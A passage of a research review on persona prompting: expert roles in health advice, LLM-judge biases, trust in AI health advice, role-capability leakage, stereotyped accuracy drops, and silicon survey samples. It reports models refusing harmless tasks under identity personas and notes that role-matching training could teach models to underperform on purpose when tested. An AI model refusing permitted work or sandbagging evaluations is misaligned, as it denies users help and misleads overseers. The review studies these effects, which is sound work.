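Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that the clinicians validated the LLM judges on safety, but the way the researchers chose the pairs weakens this claim. The LLM judges had unanimously preferred the medical persona in 25 pairs and the non-medical one in the other 25. Clinicians who always agreed with the judges would have chosen the medical persona 50% of the time, but the clinicians chose it 77.5% of the time. If their confident choices were split evenly between the two sets of pairs, the clinicians disagreed with the LLM judges in at least 27.5% of those choices.

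The clinicians were much less sure when they compared the quality of the models' reasoning on triage. The paper reports low confidence in 95.9% of responses, and a preference for the medical persona in 59.2% of choices made with at least 50% confidence. The two figures cannot both describe the same 149 responses, because that would leave only about six confident ones, and no whole number out of six is 59.2%. The 95.9% may count pairs about which at least one clinician was unsure. Either way, the clinicians could often say which advice seemed safer, but they gave little support to the idea that the role improved the model's reasoning.

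### Roles for advice and for explanation

Most people who ask a model for expert help want several paragraphs rather than a multiple-choice answer. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* tested such longer answers with 1,140 questions for 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answered each question four times, each time with a different prompt. One prompt had no role, one had a simple role such as "You are an expert economist", and two had longer role descriptions that software picked from a collection to match the question. In the better of these two, Gemini Flash chose the description from a shortlist. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 on six measures, without knowing which prompt had produced them.

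| Claude Haiku 4.5's average score | No role | Simple expert role | Detailed role chosen by Gemini Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six measures | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The detailed roles increased depth and reduced clarity more than the simple one did, while accuracy barely changed. Safety improved with the detailed roles but declined with the simple one, so the improvement probably came from something in the longer descriptions rather than the job title.

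The effect depended on what the user wanted. On 850 requests for advice, such as whether to worry about chest pain on the stairs, the detailed role raised the average score from 4.376 to 4.403. On 284 requests for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, it lowered the score from 4.435 to 4.319, a drop about four times as large as the gain on advice. Someone with chest pain may need an expert's caveats, but an economist's caveats and terminology do little to help someone who asks how interest rates work.

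The detailed role scored higher than no role in medicine (4.457 against 4.394) and psychology (4.445 against 4.389), but no role scored highest in the other four fields. The medical and psychological questions were also more often requests for advice, so the effect of subject is hard to separate from the effect of question type.

### Depth, jargon and length

The depth score is weaker evidence of expertise than it appears. The detailed role descriptions were written to encourage professional terminology and a specialist's framing of problems, and they also made the answers substantially longer. An answer could therefore score higher for depth because it used more specialist terms, even if it showed no greater knowledge of cardiology. The paper warns that LLM judges may favour long, structured and professional-sounding answers.

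There is good evidence that LLM judges have trouble with this distinction. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite 600 research ideas from conference papers. Some versions changed only the style, for example by making the idea sound grander or more certain. Others added substance, removed it or introduced a flaw in the logic. LLM judges gave the version with more substance a higher score in only 50.4% of comparisons. When they compared a plain version of a strong idea with a well-presented weak one, the strong idea won 55.4% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so rates near 50% don't necessarily mean the judges were guessing, but they often missed differences they should have noticed.

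The judges improved when a second model first described the text's style and told them to ignore that style. They then preferred the strong idea to the weak but well-presented one in 89.9% of comparisons. Anyone scoring expert personas could use the same method.

Formatting may bias LLM judges more than length does. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five LLM judges strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to plain prose with identical content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, compared with an average of 57% for two human readers. The LLM judges' bias towards longer answers was much smaller. The study tested general answers, not expert personas, but a bias towards formatting could also favour a role that leads a model to organise its advice under headings.

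A language model's answer can be well written but unsound, as a legal example shows. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. The examining committee thought their style and language exceptionally good, so a non-lawyer would have had little reason to doubt them. But none of the models produced a logically sound judgment based on the right provisions, and some cited laws that do not exist.

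Researchers could test whether a role adds real depth by taking the answers written without a role and rewriting them in a specialist's vocabulary, adding no new information. If the depth score rises by as much as it did with the role, the judge is rewarding vocabulary. Specialists could also list the points a good answer needs before anyone sees the models' answers. They could then count how many of those points each answer includes and how many of its other claims are wrong.

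### Titles, white coats and trust

Human readers have the same difficulty, and a professional title could make it worse if it led them to trust an answer more than they should. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave 2,280 people identical answers to medical questions, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited, and varied only the supposed author. Participants rated the advice as more reliable when they were told it came from a human physician than when they were told it came from an AI or from a physician working with an AI.

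Calling an AI a nurse does not seem to give it a human nurse's credibility. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults advice from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, participants rated the advice's credibility at 3.53 for the human nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. The difference between the two AIs could easily be due to chance. However, people who were sceptical of doctors tended to think the AI nurse more competent, so a title might have more influence on those least likely to check the advice with a doctor.

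Whether the advice matched people's expectations mattered almost as much as who gave it. All the advice was accurate, but advice that sounded right scored 3.46 and advice that sounded wrong scored 3.12. The gap was wider for chest pain than for diet. People could therefore trust a model that imitates what they expect a doctor to say more than one that gives correct but surprising advice.

*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) reports a study in urban India in which participants compared two chatbots. Verity followed medical guidelines and offered patients options, while Max was more directive and readily prescribed medicine. Many participants found Max more credible. Imitating what they expected of a doctor made Max more convincing but its advice worse. One participant said that Max "sounds more like a doctor", and another found Verity less believable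 because a typical Indian doctor does not offer so many choices. Several took advice to rest as a refusal to help.

Appearance may have a similar effect. In *The Impact of Avatar Appearance on the Persuasiveness of a Short Video*, viewers found health advice more persuasive from avatars in white coats than from avatars in hoodies. But an apparent effect of a professional title can come from other features of the persona. Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized factorial experiment*, showed 494 Black women in the United States a scripted chatbot about breast cancer screening. It scored 3.71 out of 5 for trust with a doctor persona, 3.68 with a breast cancer survivor persona and 3.53 without a persona. Both personas also had a name, a picture and a more personal way of writing, which the version without a persona lacked. The overall test across all versions found no significant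 difference.

Some participants in that experiment liked seeing a Black woman, while others found the name "Dr. Ebony" stereotypical or patronising. Several also objected to a chatbot claiming that a mammogram had saved its life. False claims about a persona's own experience can make users trust it less.

The wording of an answer can affect trust more than its label does. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), labelling health information as the work of human professionals raised trust from 3.67 to 3.80. But text written by a language model scored 3.85, compared with 3.62 for text written by humans, regardless of the label. Removing a chatbot's job title would therefore leave much of its persuasiveness intact.

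This matters because people are only slightly better than chance at telling good answers from bad ones. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), users of a chatbot gave its correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.78 and its incorrect answers 3.63. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants never learned the correct answers, an adviser that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%.

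Patients rarely get feedback that clear. One participant in India said their doctor always gives antibiotics for a fever. Most fevers pass without them, so a patient who follows Max's advice will usually recover and may well conclude that Max was right.

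## Whether a model takes on a role's real limits or stereotyped ones

Expert roles are supposed to improve a model's answers, but many other roles should limit what the model can do. A model playing a six-year-old should fail at calculus, as six-year-olds do, but one playing a wheelchair user should do calculus as well as it does without a role, because using a wheelchair has no bearing on mathematics. A portrayal is unfaithful if it keeps abilities that a person in the role would really lack, or drops abilities that such a person lacks only according to a stereotype.

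### Kindergarteners who pass A-levels

Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026), in *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, tested for what they call role-capability leakage, in which a model sounds like its role but can do things the role could not. They collected 1,568 multiple-choice questions, 392 from each of four levels: New York State's tests for grades 3 to 5, its tests for grades 6 to 8, its high-school exams, and A-levels, which British pupils usually take at 18. The roles were a kindergartener, a primary school student, a middle school student, a high school student, a college student and a university teacher. All the questions are above the kindergartener's level but within the college student's and the teacher's.

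Without a role, the three small reasoning models, Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen3.5-4B and OLMo-3-7B-Think, got 89.0%, 91.6% and 85.9% of the questions right. On the Fidelity measure, scores should follow the order of the roles' education, but when the prompt only named the role, as in "You are a kindergarten student", overall accuracy hardly differed between roles. On questions above the role's level, the models scored 84.4%, 89.8% and 81.1%. Even as kindergarteners, they got 73% to 86% of the A-level questions right. Two larger Gemma models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

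One of the questions asked for a factor of x⁴ − x³ − 11x² + 5x + 30. Qwen, playing a kindergartener, tested x = −2, wrote "Oh! It equals zero!" and gave the right answer. In its working, it had written that kindergarteners do not learn polynomials but that "failing to answer the user's intent is worse". That is a fair reading of the prompt, which required a letter from A to D and did not allow "I don't know". A real kindergartener would have had to guess, and would have been right about a quarter of the time.

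An LLM judge, GPT-OSS-20B, rated from 0 to 2 how well the models sounded like their roles. The averages were 1.39 for Gemma, 1.50 for Qwen and 1.22 for OLMo. OLMo's ratings varied so much between roles that at least one role must have scored below 0.5, so OLMo sometimes kept the ability and also failed to sound like the role.

### Prompts that impose limits

Sarapat and colleagues then tried seven prompts that described the role in more detail. The table gives each model's accuracy on questions within the role's level, and then on questions above that level. Faithful role-play should keep the first accuracy high and lower the second.

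| What the prompt contained | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role only | 91.2% / 84.4% | 93.1% / 89.8% | 88.1% / 81.1% |
| Role, its abilities and its way of speaking | 91.0% / 83.0% | 92.6% / 87.3% | 88.1% / 80.8% |
| Model reasoning for the role, with orders to guess if a question is too hard | 89.6% / 66.7% | 88.1% / 73.3% | 87.7% / 78.6% |
| Rules against using knowledge beyond the role | 87.4% / 51.9% | 92.7% / 65.1% | 88.7% / 80.5% |
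| Instruction to answer "idk" if a question is too hard | 78.8% / 37.2% | 92.0% / 43.4% | 87.8% / 80.2% |
| The "idk" instruction and a list of what the role has learned | 89.6% / 55.5% | 92.4% / 69.6% | 88.1% / 81.5% |
| Rules, "idk" and a pre-written start to the model's reasoning | 87.0% / 49.8% | 87.3% / 52.7% | 51.1% / 24.9% |
| The same, with the list of what the role has learned | 87.9% / 56.8% | 87.9% / 46.4% | 68.4% / 37.3% |

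The best prompt for Qwen was also one of the shortest, a single sentence telling it to answer "idk". It halved Qwen's accuracy on questions above the role's level and lowered it by about one point on the rest. The same sentence also worked on Gemma, but it lowered accuracy by 12 points on questions the role should have been able to answer. Listing what the role had learned made both models answer more of the questions that were too hard for the role, when it was meant to make them answer fewer.

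None of the ordinary prompts had much effect on OLMo. Sarapat and colleagues noticed that it rarely mentioned its role while reasoning, so they wrote the opening of its reasoning themselves, naming the role and adding that, if the question is beyond it, "I will not try to understand the question". OLMo's accuracy on questions above the role's level fell from 81.1% to 24.9%, but its accuracy on questions within that level also fell, from 88.1% to 51.1%. It lost points even on elementary questions, and its reasoning became less coherent. The inserted text strongly encourages giving up, so OLMo may have been following that cue to refuse rather than applying the limits of the role's knowledge. Adding the list of what the role had learned recovered about half of the loss.

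A model could get a perfect score on this test without answering like a real pupil, because the test defines a middle school student as someone who knows everything up to grade 8 and nothing after it. Real pupils get many questions from their own year wrong and some harder ones right, and no pupils took the test for comparison. The scoring also counts "idk" as a wrong answer, so it doesn't distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that makes a child's mistake.

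### Playing a weak student

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, asked models to get things wrong on purpose. In early trials, one-sentence descriptions of a strong and a weak student produced identical answers. The researchers therefore wrote a long description of a middle school student who makes careless errors, second-guesses every step and counts on fingers, and told the model to make realistic mistakes. Seven models answered 100 school word problems three times each. In another version, the models also reviewed their answers and revised them to better fit the student.

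| Model | No persona | Weak student | Weak student, after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

According to the paper's introduction, the loss was below 5% for most models, but four of the seven lost more than 12 points. Claude's fall to 27% shows that a capable model could play a weak student if the instructions were forceful enough. o1, the only reasoning model in the group, was the exception. It hesitated and made mistakes in character, then corrected them and reached the right answer. Post-training that rewards correct final answers may have made this habit hard to suppress.

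Adding a race to the description made several of the simulated weak students better at mathematics. Claude's accuracy rose from 74% to 89% for an African American student, 88% for a white one and 90% for a Hispanic one. A stereotype about race and mathematics should have produced much larger differences between these three figures. More likely, the extra text made the model follow the instruction to make mistakes less closely. The differences between groups were also small for most other models, and with only 100 problems they could be noise.

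### Stereotyped limits in the models of 2023

Researchers first found that personas could lower a model's abilities in 2023, and some of those changes looked lifelike. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) had models play people of different ages in a two-armed bandit task, a game in which the player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. The models' willingness to explore changed with the age they played, as people's does when they grow up. Models playing an expert in the relevant field also did better than models playing an expert in another field. But when models played roles in a task that combined images and text, the results reflected social biases about age, gender and race.

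*Bias Runs Deep* (Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest early experiment. The researchers gave models 19 identities, covering race, gender, religion, disability and politics, and set them 24 tests in subjects such as mathematics, law, medicine and programming. The main results are for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and are averaged over three wordings of the persona prompt, with three runs each. None of the identities would justify worse performance on the tests.

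Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored on average 33% lower when answering as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied person, a relative drop equivalent to going from 60% to 40%. The gap was significant on 23 of the 24 tests. When answering as a religious person, the model lost 69% of its accuracy in college chemistry. When the researchers asked the model directly, its reply was that disability does not affect mathematical ability.

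Many of the errors were refusals. In answer to a law question, the model wrote that a physically disabled person could not carry out legal research. As a Donald Trump supporter, it wrote that it supported the president's policies and so did not know much about transition metals. Refusals made up 58% of the disabled persona's errors and 49% of the religious persona's. To exclude refusals, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that both had answered. As a Trump supporter, the model still scored 39% lower in college mathematics than as a Barack Obama supporter, although that test has only 99 questions.

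The pattern departs from some familiar prejudices. The woman persona scored highest of all 19, and the atheist persona did significantly worse than a plain "human" on at least 20 of the 24 tests. The prompts may also have contributed. One told the model that its responses "should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona", which implies that the persona's abilities are unusual. The gap varied with the wording, and the disabled persona's average loss rose from 40% to 53% with the worst of the three prompts.

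Gupta and colleagues told the model not to refuse, not to make stereotypical assumptions, and to treat the persona as being as competent as any human. These instructions had little or no effect, and the last one even widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas. Adding an occupation to the persona helped, such as changing "a physically disabled person" to "a physically disabled historian" for history questions. The model already had the knowledge, and the occupation seems to have countered the assumption that the persona lacked it.

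Personas also changed how toxic a model's output was. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) gave ChatGPT 90 personas and had it write about 123 subjects, including genders and races. Some personas made its output up to six times as toxic as the default. Toxicity varied with the persona's identity and with how favorably the model described the persona, and the output was more toxic about some groups than others.

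### What newer models do

The effect was already weaker in GPT-4 Turbo, the best model of late 2023. In that model, Gupta and colleagues found significant differences from the "human" persona for 5 of the 12 identities they tested, and a far smaller gap for disability. But the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 had larger gaps than the June version.

In the closest retest, *DIF*, Yin and Huang (2025) gave eight open-weight models 1,000 multiple-choice school mathematics problems. Their prompts described "a helpful American assistant", differed only in the identity, and told the model to embody it closely. Playing a physically disabled American cut Llama-3.2-3B's score from 302 correct answers to 165. With the same persona, Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 597 and Llama-3.1-70B went from 602 to 601. On average, an identity changed Llama-3.2-3B's score by 11% and Llama-3.3-70B's by 0.7%.

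Even the small model's losses only partly match stereotypes. Its score also fell to 210 as an Asian American and 214 as a Jewish American, although both groups are stereotyped as good at mathematics. To test whether any unfamiliar word would have the same effect, Yin and Huang replaced the identities with random strings. Real identities changed the scores more than random strings did in four of the eight models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.3-70B, so an identity's meaning does affect scores, but not always in the way a stereotype would predict.

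Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 2.5 Plus and Mixtral 8x22B on 1,800 exam questions in 18 subjects. They compared personas of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant types in 720 pairs and found five significant differences, though chance alone could have produced about 36 at the 5% threshold. Two remained significant after correction for the number of tests. With only 100 questions per subject, the test could have missed differences of a few points, and it left out disability and religion, where Gupta and colleagues had found the largest gaps. But other results also show small differences. In *From Single to Societal* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on difficult science questions varied by only 2.2 points between gender personas.

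Refusals have declined in most model families too. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open-weight models 15 identities and three harmless tasks. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Llama-2-13B refused 87% of the time, Llama-3-8B 23% and Llama-3.2-3B 0.1%. Refusals rose in the Gemma family. The first Gemma models hardly refused at all, but the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 refused 13% of these requests with a persona and almost none without one. On a logic test, the 16 models refused an average of 1.4% of the time.

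Their results also suggest that some refusals may come from training models to be careful about race, which could make them avoid any persona defined by it. The Llama 2, 3 and 3.1 models refused 48% of the time with the Black persona and 41% of the time with the white persona. This training would probably explain the refusals with the white persona, which a belief that Black people are less able would not explain.

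These newer models still show bias, but on questions with no answer key, so checking only exam scores would miss it. Sorokovikova and colleagues also had users describe themselves and ask what salary to request. The suggestions differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons between groups, and women often got lower figures than men for the same job. The identity in that test belonged to the user rather than to a persona the model was playing, but Hinostroza Fuentes et al. (2026), in *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, found something similar in personas. When four models simulated readers' emotional reactions to identical headlines, they gave Black readers more negative reactions than white readers.

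### Party loyalty as a limit

Political personas are harder to judge because real people do reason differently when their party is involved. In what psychologists call motivated reasoning, people process information to reach a conclusion they want, such as one that agrees with their party's leaders. A Republican persona that knows no chemistry is a stereotype, but one that becomes more favourable to an energy law after hearing that Republicans back it may be realistic.

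In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) repeated four experiments that originally involved 8,558 people. In one, participants read about an energy law passed in 2007. Those who expected to have to justify their choice of party moved closer to that party's position. The researchers gave the same materials to ten models, including GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without assigning a persona. No model's answers correlated strongly with people's, and some models declined to give an opinion so often that the researchers could not analyse their answers. Without a persona, the models had no party position to defend, so the result mainly shows that the question alone does not produce the bias in these models.

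Pate and colleagues cite earlier work by Dash and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues in which assigned traits biased models in ways that resembled motivated reasoning. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), models playing a neutral social media user generally did not endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. When models were given left-wing and right-wing personas, their endorsements diverged, most of all for messages that used these techniques. *Mind the (Belief) Gap* (2025) reports that Republican personas were correct about misinformation less often than Democratic ones in every model except Qwen 2.5.

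Neither result shows whether the portrayal is accurate or a caricature. To find out, researchers would need to compare it with real Republicans' and Democrats' answers to the same items, which is also how they measure over-determination.

### Can the same model make both mistakes?

No experiment has shown that a single current model both keeps abilities its role should lack and loses others because of stereotypes. The main results suggest this pattern when combined, but the severe stereotyped losses come mainly from GPT-3.5 in 2023 and from small models, while the clearest cases of models keeping abilities they should lack come from reasoning models released later. The prompts also differed. Sarapat and colleagues' basic prompt only named the role, whereas Gupta and colleagues' prompts told the model to stay true to it. When Sarapat and colleagues added similar rules, Gemma and Qwen also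 lost a good deal of accuracy.

Wording cannot be the whole explanation, because Yin and Huang also told their models to embody the identity, and the 70-billion-parameter Llamas hardly changed. A simpler explanation is that personas of every kind now have less effect on whether a model answers a checkable question correctly. Oh and colleagues' mathematics of post-training predicts this, since rewarding correct answers makes them likely whichever speaker the model is playing. The same effect would explain why newer models no longer portray disabled people as bad at history and why they fail to portray kindergarteners as bad at calculus. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) reports results that fit this explanation. GPT-OSS, Mistral and Qwen3 changed their reasoning very little to suit a demographic persona, even on tasks that were not sensitive.

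If so, restoring a role's real limits could also restore the stereotyped ones. Sarapat and colleagues instruct the model to use only knowledge that an average person in the role "genuinely possesses". This works for a middle school student, whose syllabus anyone can look up, but a model playing a refugee has only its own assumptions about what refugees know. They warn that training models to match their abilities to their roles could reinforce such stereotypes, and could also teach models to underperform on purpose when tested.

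Researchers could test whether a model takes on a role's real limits or stereotyped ones by giving it the same questions and rules for several roles, such as a kindergartener, a refugee and a wheelchair user. A good method would lower the kindergartener's algebra score and leave the other two roles' scores unchanged. The test should include some questions that kindergarteners can answer, to detect a model that has begun to refuse every question.

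### Simulated students and patients

Trainee teachers can practise on simulated students, and pupils can learn by explaining things to them. Leakage spoils the exercise because the simulated student reaches the right answer however poor the explanation was. A simulated student that says "This is too hard for me" is not much better, since it gives the teacher no mistake to work on. A child who thinks that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, by contrast, has added the numerators together and the denominators together, and a teacher can respond to that. Senthil Kumar and colleagues say they were not trying to reproduce how real students solve problems, so even Claude's 27% may consist of errors that no child would make.

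Developers could avoid relying on the role by deciding in advance what the simulated student knows. A separate program would store this list, choose the misconception and check each reply, while the model would only put the misconception into a child's words. Sarapat and colleagues also recommend explicit skill profiles and checks on the finished answer. The best evidence of success would be a simulated student that gives the same wrong answers as real pupils, in about the same proportions, and stops giving them only after the kind of explanation that helps real pupils.

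None of these experiments used simulated patients, but the same two faults could affect them. A simulated patient who should know only that their chest feels tight might describe the symptoms in textbook order, making the diagnosis too easy for a medical student. A designer can reduce this by giving the model a list of what the patient has noticed and been told. Stereotyped limits would be harder to spot, because a trainee may share the stereotype. A simulated disabled patient who cannot follow simple instructions about a medicine, or a simulated Black patient who reacts more negatively than a white one to the same news, could teach doctors to expect the same from real patients. Before using simulated patients, a medical school should run the same case several times, changing only the patient's identity, and have clinicians and people from the groups concerned review the differences.

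## Demographic personas compared with survey answers

Surveys are the most direct check on a demographic persona, because thousands of real people have answered the same questions and stated their age, race, education and party. Researchers write each respondent's details into a prompt, ask a model the survey questions and compare its answers with the real ones. They call the simulated respondents a silicon sample. Marketers and policy analysts hope to use these samples for questions that nobody has asked real people yet.

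### The first silicon samples

Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the idea in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3 short biographies based on real respondents to American surveys and had it predict, among other things, how each person voted. The predictions varied with the biographies much as people's answers did, a match the researchers called "algorithmic fidelity".

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, published the same year, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' answers to 1,498 Pew Research Center questions with those of the American public. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, for the two sets to match. The models' answers were closer to those of some groups than others. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group did little to bring its answers closer to that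 group's.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues found a different problem. Their simulated respondents' answers were about right on average but varied too little. This also distorts the relationships between answers and traits, such as how support for a policy changes with age. According to *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), nearly half of the relationships that Bisbee and colleagues estimated differed significantly from the real ones, and a third of those had the opposite direction. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that newer simulated answers to the World Values Survey still kept only about 24% of the variance in people's answers, so their standard deviation was about half the real one.

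### A lookup table as the rival

An accuracy figure for simulated respondents means little without a baseline. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a demographic lookup table. For a white female graduate who calls herself conservative, for example, the table gives the most common answer among real respondents who fit that description. If fewer than 20 do, it matches on education and race only, and if there are still too few, it gives the most common answer overall. The researchers built the table from half of the respondents and tested it on people from the other half.

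They used ten questions from the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes, and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. For each question, they had the models simulate about 100 real respondents. One prompt asked for a single answer. The other asked for the probability of each possible answer, and they counted the most probable one as the model's prediction.

| Correct predictions of individuals | US attitudes, single answer | US attitudes, probabilities | 63 countries, single answer | 63 countries, probabilities |
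|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.7% | 58.3% | 17.0% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 58.9% | 23.6% | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.6% | 50.9% | 17.9% | 18.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 56.9% | 58.2% | 24.9% | 26.7% |
| Lookup table | 58.9% | 58.9% | 38.8% | 38.8% |

No model beat the table, though the closest, Sonnet, tied with it on American attitudes. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did better than both, with 62.2%. On values across countries, every model was at least 11 points behind the table. Some of the models' scores are also inflated because they leave out unusable responses. When asked for probabilities, Llama-3.1-8B gave no usable response to 85% of the questions about values, and Haiku gave none to 40%.

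Many of the questions about values use a ten-point scale, and exact-match scoring gives a model no credit for answering 7 when the person chose 8. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how far each prediction was from the real answer. The models were off by 1.83 to 2.05 points on average and the table by 1.74. The models' average errors were 5% to 18% larger than the table's, a much smaller gap than the exact-match scores suggest.

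The table also had an advantage because it contained real answers to the test questions, which would not be available for a new question. The comparison therefore shows that simulated respondents add little where survey data already exist. It is weaker evidence about their value for new questions, although the models' errors on old questions give no reason to expect better results on new ones.

Models may do particularly badly across countries because they rely on a general idea of each nation. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) tested two open-weight models on 42 questions from the European Social Survey in 30 countries. The models' answers reflected assumptions about countries more than the attitudes of individuals. Even for national averages, taking the mean of neighbouring countries worked better than using a model.

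### Right totals, wrong people

The models did much better at reproducing how many people chose each answer. Chen and colleagues measured this with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. When Sonnet gave single answers, the divergence was 0.082 for American attitudes and 0.274 for values across countries. When it gave probabilities instead, the figures fell to 0.017 and 0.037. Asking for probabilities is the better choice for a researcher who only wants a rough estimate of how a whole population will answer.

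Single answers misrepresent a group because a model tends to repeat the most likely option. If 60% of a group would answer yes, a model that always gives the most likely answer produces a yes for everyone. For questions that let respondents tick several boxes, *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (2026) describes a more extreme form of this error, in which some options get no ticks from any simulated respondent.

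Simulated respondents can match a survey's totals even if none of them answers like a real person. Suppose half of a population supports both gun control and legal abortion, and the other half opposes both. If half of the simulated respondents support only gun control and the rest support only legal abortion, the total for each question is correct, but no simulated respondent gives the same pair of answers as a real person.

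Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this with 100 questions from each of two American surveys. For each real respondent, they found the simulated respondent with the most similar answers and measured the distance between the two sets of answers. They used the 95th percentile of these distances to focus on the people the simulation covered worst. They then divided it by the same figure for real respondents and their nearest real neighbours. A result of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another sample of real people would.

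Six models, including GPT-5.4-nano and Llama-3.3-70B, scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on the World Values Survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on an election survey. Lower scores are better. The researchers also made up respondents by drawing each answer independently at random from the real totals. These made-up respondents scored 1.16 and 1.25, better than all six models. A statistical method that also used the correlations between pairs of questions scored 1.04 and 1.09.

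Both methods, like the lookup table, had access to the real answers. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' totals to match the real ones, all six models beat the random mixtures, so wrong totals caused part of the problem. The adjusted models still did worse than the method that used correlations, as did the larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in every setting the researchers tried.

### How much a group explains

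A simulation can also get the totals right and exaggerate the differences between groups. To measure this, Chen and colleagues used η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that goes with group membership:

η² = variation between groups / total variation

It is 0 if every group has the same average answer, and 1 if knowing people's group is enough to know their answer.

Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another group of the same size agree with a statement. If agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as 0, the overall average is 0.5. Each group's average is 0.05 away from that, so the variation between groups is 0.05², or 0.0025. The total variation of an even split is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Dividing the variation between groups by the total variation gives an η² of 0.01.

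| Invented example | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Overall | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 55% | 45% | 50% | 0.01 |
| Model | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.64 |

In the model's version, each group's average is 0.4 away from the middle, so η² is 0.16 / 0.25, or 0.64. The overall average is 50% in both versions, so a researcher who checked only that would miss the difference. In this example η² grows with the square of the gap between the groups, so the model's gap, which is eight times as wide, makes η² 64 times as large.

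Chen and colleagues' stereotyping index is the model's η² minus the real one, here 0.63. A positive index means that group membership explains more of the variation in the model's answers than in real people's. In their most extreme case, confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' answers and up to about 67% in the models' answers. The share of Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranges only from 13% to 24% across seven political groups. Social position can affect what people know, as standpoint theorists argue, and still be a poor predictor of how they will answer a particular question.

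The typical case is far milder than the one for banks, where the index is about 0.65. The median index for each model and prompt ranged from 0.026 to 0.104 for American attitudes and, leaving out Llama-3.1-8B's unusable responses, from 0.030 to 0.136 for values across countries. The American medians come from only three questions, on happiness, banks and whether women should stay at home, because η² requires answers that fall in a natural order. On the question about women, political views explained about 10% of the variation among people and 60% to 69% in the models. A second measure, which works for all ten questions, also showed over-determination, which for Sonnet was statistically significant in 22 of 40 combinations of question and group.

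The medians may also be too high. Chen and colleagues calculated η² for people from the full surveys, but for models from only about 100 respondents per question. In a sample that small, groups differ by chance. With seven political groups and 100 respondents, answers unrelated to politics would still give an average η² of about 6/99, or 0.06, which is as large as several of the medians. None of the researchers' four checks on their estimates addresses this effect, though it cannot explain an index of 0.65.

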